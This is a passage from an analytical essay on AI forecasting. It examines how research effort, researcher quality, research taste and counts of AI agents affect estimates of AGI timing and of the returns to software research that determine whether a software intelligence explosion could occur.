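Faster growth has a limited effect on raising the forecast, because it also means that researchers had already failed more often by 2020. If growth is constant, the forecast cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, however fast the field grows. The first-trial probability matters more. With growth of 11%, the forecast is 3.3% if the chance of success in the first calendar year was 1/1000, and 13% if it was 1/100.

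The forecast also depends on the growth rate of the comparison field. When Davidson used 8.6%, which is at the high end for individual research fields, the forecast fell to 5.1%.

#### What a quality adjustment would do

Suppose average quality in AI falls by 1.2% a year, as Ekerdt and Wu's estimates imply for American research. Effort then grows by 9.7% a year instead of 11%, and the forecast drops from 7.9% to 7.4%.

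However, the 4.3% for the comparison field needs the same correction. It comes from dividing research spending by wages, which may miss much of any decline in researchers' ability. If quality in the comparison field also fell by 1.2% a year, effort there grew by only 3.0% a year. AI's growth then looks more unusual, and the forecast rises to 9.0%. In that case, correcting only the AI figure moves the forecast in the wrong direction.

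#### What the level does

With the earlier estimate of 970,000 researcher-years by the end of 2025, we can apply Davidson's method without assuming constant growth since 1956. Going from 50 researcher-years to 970,000 takes about 990 increases of 1%. If the field keeps growing by 12% a year, there will be another 120 or so increases by the end of 2036. With Davidson's other assumptions, the chance of AGI in those 11 years is 5.1%.

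The range for the total was 300,000 to 3 million researcher-years. At the lower end the forecast is 5.4% and at the upper end 4.9%, so a tenfold uncertainty about the size of the field changes the forecast by half a percentage point. Future growth has a much larger effect. The forecast is 3.3% if the number of researchers stops growing and 7.7% if it grows by 25% a year.

Davidson deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are, so none of these percentages is a full forecast. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI has improved so much since then that it may now make them too low. He also gave researcher-years an initial weight of only 30% in his central estimate of about 8%. Calendar years and computing power got 30% each, and the possibility that AGI is impossible got 10%.

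### Returns to research in software

Growth rates matter more when forecasters ask whether AI could speed up its own development. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while hardware stayed the same. Better software would let the same chips run more AI systems doing research, which would improve the software further. If progress kept getting faster, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

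Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still.

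Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. To measure this, let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the total research effort so far, and suppose that

A = c × R^r

where c is a constant. The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles when total effort doubles once. Taking logarithms and looking at how both sides change over time gives

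r = g_A / g_R

where g_A and g_R are the growth rates of A and R. If yearly effort has grown steadily for a long time, total effort grows at the same rate, and a forecaster can use the growth rate of yearly effort as g_R.

The threshold of 1 follows from the definition. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, while the number of AI researchers doubles. Each doubling therefore takes

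2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last. At r = 1 this is exactly 1, and software doubles at a steady pace. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. At r = 3 it takes 63% as long.

In Jones's growth model, technology grows at a constant rate only if research effort grows (1 − φ) times as fast as technology, so r = 1 / (1 − φ). Ekerdt and Wu's correction for researchers' ability raises φ from about −0.8 to roughly zero, which raises r for American research as a whole from about 0.56 to about 1.

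#### How quality changes the result

An invented example shows how much r could change in AI. In it, software efficiency grows by 30% a year and the number of researchers by 25%. These are continuous growth rates, so they can be added and subtracted.

| Change in average quality per year | Growth in effort per year | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8% | 17% | 1.8 | 26% shorter |
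| 0% | 25% | 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| +8% | 33% | 0.9 | 7% longer |

If quality is falling, the field has made the same progress with less quality-adjusted research, so returns are higher than an estimate based on headcount alone. If quality is rising by more than 5% a year, r is below 1 and there is no explosion.

The real changes are probably much smaller than 8% a year. A fall of 1.2% a year would raise r only from 1.2 to 1.26. The same fall mattered much more in Ekerdt and Wu's study because the number of American researchers grew by only about 3% a year, so the fall offset a large part of that growth. It offsets very little of the growth in AI because the field is growing so much faster.

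Crossing the threshold also makes less difference at first than the word "explosion" implies. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.9, software still doubles about nine times in the first year, improving roughly 500-fold. If r is 1.2, the formula gives unlimited progress after about nine months. Progress would hit physical limits before then, but nobody knows how far away they are.

#### Estimates from real data

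Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r for computer vision, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Forethought gives their median estimate as 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

Forethought warns that average researcher quality may have changed over this period, or that a different headcount might be more appropriate. If r is 1.4 and the number of researchers grew by 20% a year, software improved by 28% a year, and quality would have had to rise by 8% a year to bring r down to 1. That seems unlikely, but the range for r already extends below 1 without any adjustment, so noise in the data is a bigger problem than quality.

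A further difficulty is that these estimates concern the cost of training a system, whereas the feedback loop in Forethought's example depends on the cost of running one. Estimates for other kinds of software also vary widely:

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
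| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last estimate of r divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought advises particular caution about this estimate. Programming jobs grew 12-fold from 1970 to 2014, or 5.8% a year, while bachelor's degrees in computer science grew 25-fold, or 7.6% a year. Using only jobs would give an r of 4.8, and using only degrees would give 3.7. Neither series measures the number of people who improved the algorithms.

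#### Which researchers to count

The choice of headcount can matter far more than any plausible quality adjustment. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, which is a continuous growth rate of 139% a year. Dividing this by the growth rates from earlier sections gives very different values of r:

| Headcount | Growth per year | Continuous rate | Implied r |
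|---|---|---|---|
| The whole AI field, central estimate | 12% | 11% | 12 |
| Authors at NeurIPS, 2022–2025 | 39% | 33% | 4.2 |
| Anthropic's researchers, if half its early staff did research | 53% | 43% | 3.3 |
| All of Anthropic's staff | 170% | 99% | 1.4 |

I would not treat any of these as an estimate, because the periods differ and total effort lags behind a sudden rise in hiring. But they show why "the number of AI researchers" is too vague for this purpose. Forethought believed there might be hundreds of thousands of people doing some form of AI software research, the vast majority of them not working on the most capable systems. If research effort moved from other AI topics to language models, the relevant effort grew faster than the whole field, and using the field's growth rate makes r too high.

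Forethought's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. This range allows for new capabilities and for improvements after training, such as better prompting, which studies of training efficiency leave out.

However, all the historical progress took place while computing power was growing quickly. More computing power lets researchers run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress credited to growth in the number of researchers may have come from hardware. Forethought lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, which leaves the threshold in the middle of the range.

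This correction can be large. If computing power in the invented field grows by 100% a year and the number of researchers by 25%, the exponents that Douglas and Verstyuk use give growth in combined effort of 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 25% = 40%. With software improving by 30%, r falls from 1.2 to 0.75. The threshold for accelerating progress also rises. With fixed hardware, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies combined effort by only 2^0.8, or 1.74, so r would have to exceed 1.25.

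Forethought also discusses objections to this correction. Better algorithms let experiments use less compute, so researchers could run more of them on the same chips. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate to larger systems, as OpenAI did for some properties of GPT-4. It is still unclear whether these methods would make up for the missing hardware, and counting researchers more accurately would not settle the question.

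### The gap between median and top researchers

If computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, the quality of each experiment matters more than the number of people proposing experiments. A laboratory that can run 100 experiments a month gains little by doubling its research staff, but it could make several times as much progress with the same chips by choosing better experiments.

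The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats this ability separately as research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model first predicts when AI will automate all of a leading company's coding, and then when AI will match the taste of the company's best human researcher. After that, progress can keep accelerating through better taste alone if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. This is the same kind of comparison that r measures, except that researchers become better instead of more numerous.

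The group also uses the gap between the median and the top human researcher to define a "superintelligent AI researcher", which must exceed the top human by twice that gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier version of the forecast, that they measure these gaps on a logarithmic scale. If the top researcher is k times as good as the median one, the superintelligent researcher must therefore be k² times as good as the top researcher and k³ times as good as the median.

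In the newer model k is 3.7, which makes the superintelligent researcher about 14 times as good as the best human and 51 times as good as the median. These figures would be 4 and 8 if k were 2, and 100 and 1,000 if k were 10. The definition of the milestone is therefore very sensitive to even modest errors in the measured gap between human researchers.

The evidence for k consists of researchers' opinions. Kokotajlo and Lifland relied heavily on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical research teams. On one reading of the answers, a company staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers, and 2.5 times as fast as the company with its actual staff.

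A later survey asked 12 people how taste varies between researchers. Their answers were roughly consistent with taste rising by a constant percentage for each standard deviation above the median. Twelve responses are too few to establish this pattern, and assuming that it continues far beyond the best human is a much bigger step.

#### More equal than citations suggest

A gap of 3.7 between the top and median researcher implies a fairly equal distribution. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median and taste follows a log-normal distribution, the best 1% of researchers account for about 3% of the total. Under Lotka's law, the most prolific 1% write 18% of papers, and Ioannidis and colleagues found that 1% of scientists had written 40% of all papers.

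Some of the difference is justified. A leading AI company hires selectively, so its staff doesn't include the worst researchers in the field. Taste is also only part of what makes a researcher productive. Someone with twice the taste who also works faster and attracts better colleagues could easily produce ten times as many important papers.

But the survey answers also suggest that a simple average understates the influence of the best researchers. If an all-top company is 6.25 times as fast as an all-median one and 2.5 times as fast as the real one, the real company must be 2.5 times as fast as the all-median one. Under the log-normal distribution, however, average taste is only 10% higher than median taste. Speed and taste aren't directly comparable, but the best people in a real company presumably improve their colleagues' work as well as their own. For example, if one person with excellent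 judgement chooses the experiments for a team of 50, the team's output depends much more on her judgement than on the team's average.

The AI Futures model averages across researchers, and the definition of effective research effort adds up individual quality weights. Both have the same weakness, which is that one researcher's contribution can be hard to separate from her colleagues'. An expert judging a team leader's dossier can give her credit for choosing the experiments, but must then give her colleagues less credit for the results. The expert could easily count her contribution twice, or miss it if the dossier contains only papers she helped write.

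### Counting AI agents

The difference between quantity and quality becomes much larger when AI systems do some of the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a "superhuman coder" as an AI system whose agents each finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best coder, and which the company could run as 30 agents for every human researcher it has. By number and speed alone, these agents would supply 900 times as much coding labour as the human staff. Yet Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that software research would progress only five times as fast, because people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

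The forecasters estimate a 25-fold speed-up for a system that matches the best human researcher in every research task, with the same number and speed of agents. Adding good judgement therefore speeds up progress by another factor of five without adding agents. These multipliers are rough guesses, but a headcount that treated both kinds of agent as researchers would not capture the main difference between them, which is their judgement.

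Real figures are starting to appear. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents at a time. If they work around the clock, they put in nearly five times as many hours as the same number of full-time workers. By hours alone, they would equal about 146,000 full-time researchers, more than the central estimate of 100,000 for the whole human field in 2025.

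Hours are a poor measure, though, because agents may need much more time than people for the same work. Forethought describes a hypothetical in which early automated researchers need thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one, so ten million of them would do as much research as a few thousand experts. If Anthropic's agents needed 3,000 seconds for each human second, all 30,000 would equal about 50 full-time researchers. The real number could be far from both 50 and 146,000, and it surely differs between kinds of work.

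Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked at whole research projects instead of hours. They gave agents research questions from unpublished papers, and the agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. There were only two cases, and the original authors may have judged other approaches to their own questions harshly. Still, the outcome fits giving agents a high quality weight for engineering and a low one for research judgement.

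A single weight for each agent would hide this difference. Suppose a project needs 20 hours of engineering and 20 hours of judgement, and agents can do only the engineering. The first agent saves a researcher half her time, but she still has to do the 20 hours of judgement even if a thousand more are added.

Anthropic's post also reports that the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so independent raters should check them. Even an accurate share would be hard to convert into an equivalent number of researchers. If Claude did 26% of a fixed amount of work and people spent all the time they saved on the rest, the same staff could complete 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. If the 26% is mostly extra experiments that nobody would have bothered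 to run before, the gain could be much smaller.

#### Researchers' time

Records of how people spend their working time would make such figures easier to interpret. Suppose each project in the example needs 20 hours of human judgement with or without agents, while agents reduce the human time for engineering from 20 hours to five. A researcher then spends 25 hours on a project instead of 40, so she can complete 1.6 times as many. Judgement rises from 50% to 80% of her working time, also a factor of 1.6. As long as each project needs the same amount of human judgement, a forecaster could estimate the gain from time records alone, without deciding how many people an agent is worth.

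The estimate would be wrong if agents reduced the time needed for judgement, too, or if researchers had to spend longer checking work they had not done themselves. If computing power were short, researchers could have more time to think but be unable to run more experiments. Companies would therefore need to report completed projects and computing power as well as hours. The staff figures that Cunningham and colleagues request from AI companies would also be more useful alongside time records.

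Until such data exist, it seems best to keep human researcher-years and AI labour in separate series. If a forecaster adds 30,000 agents to a human headcount in 2026, the field appears to grow enormously that year, and any estimate of r from that year's growth will mostly reflect the weight she gave each agent.
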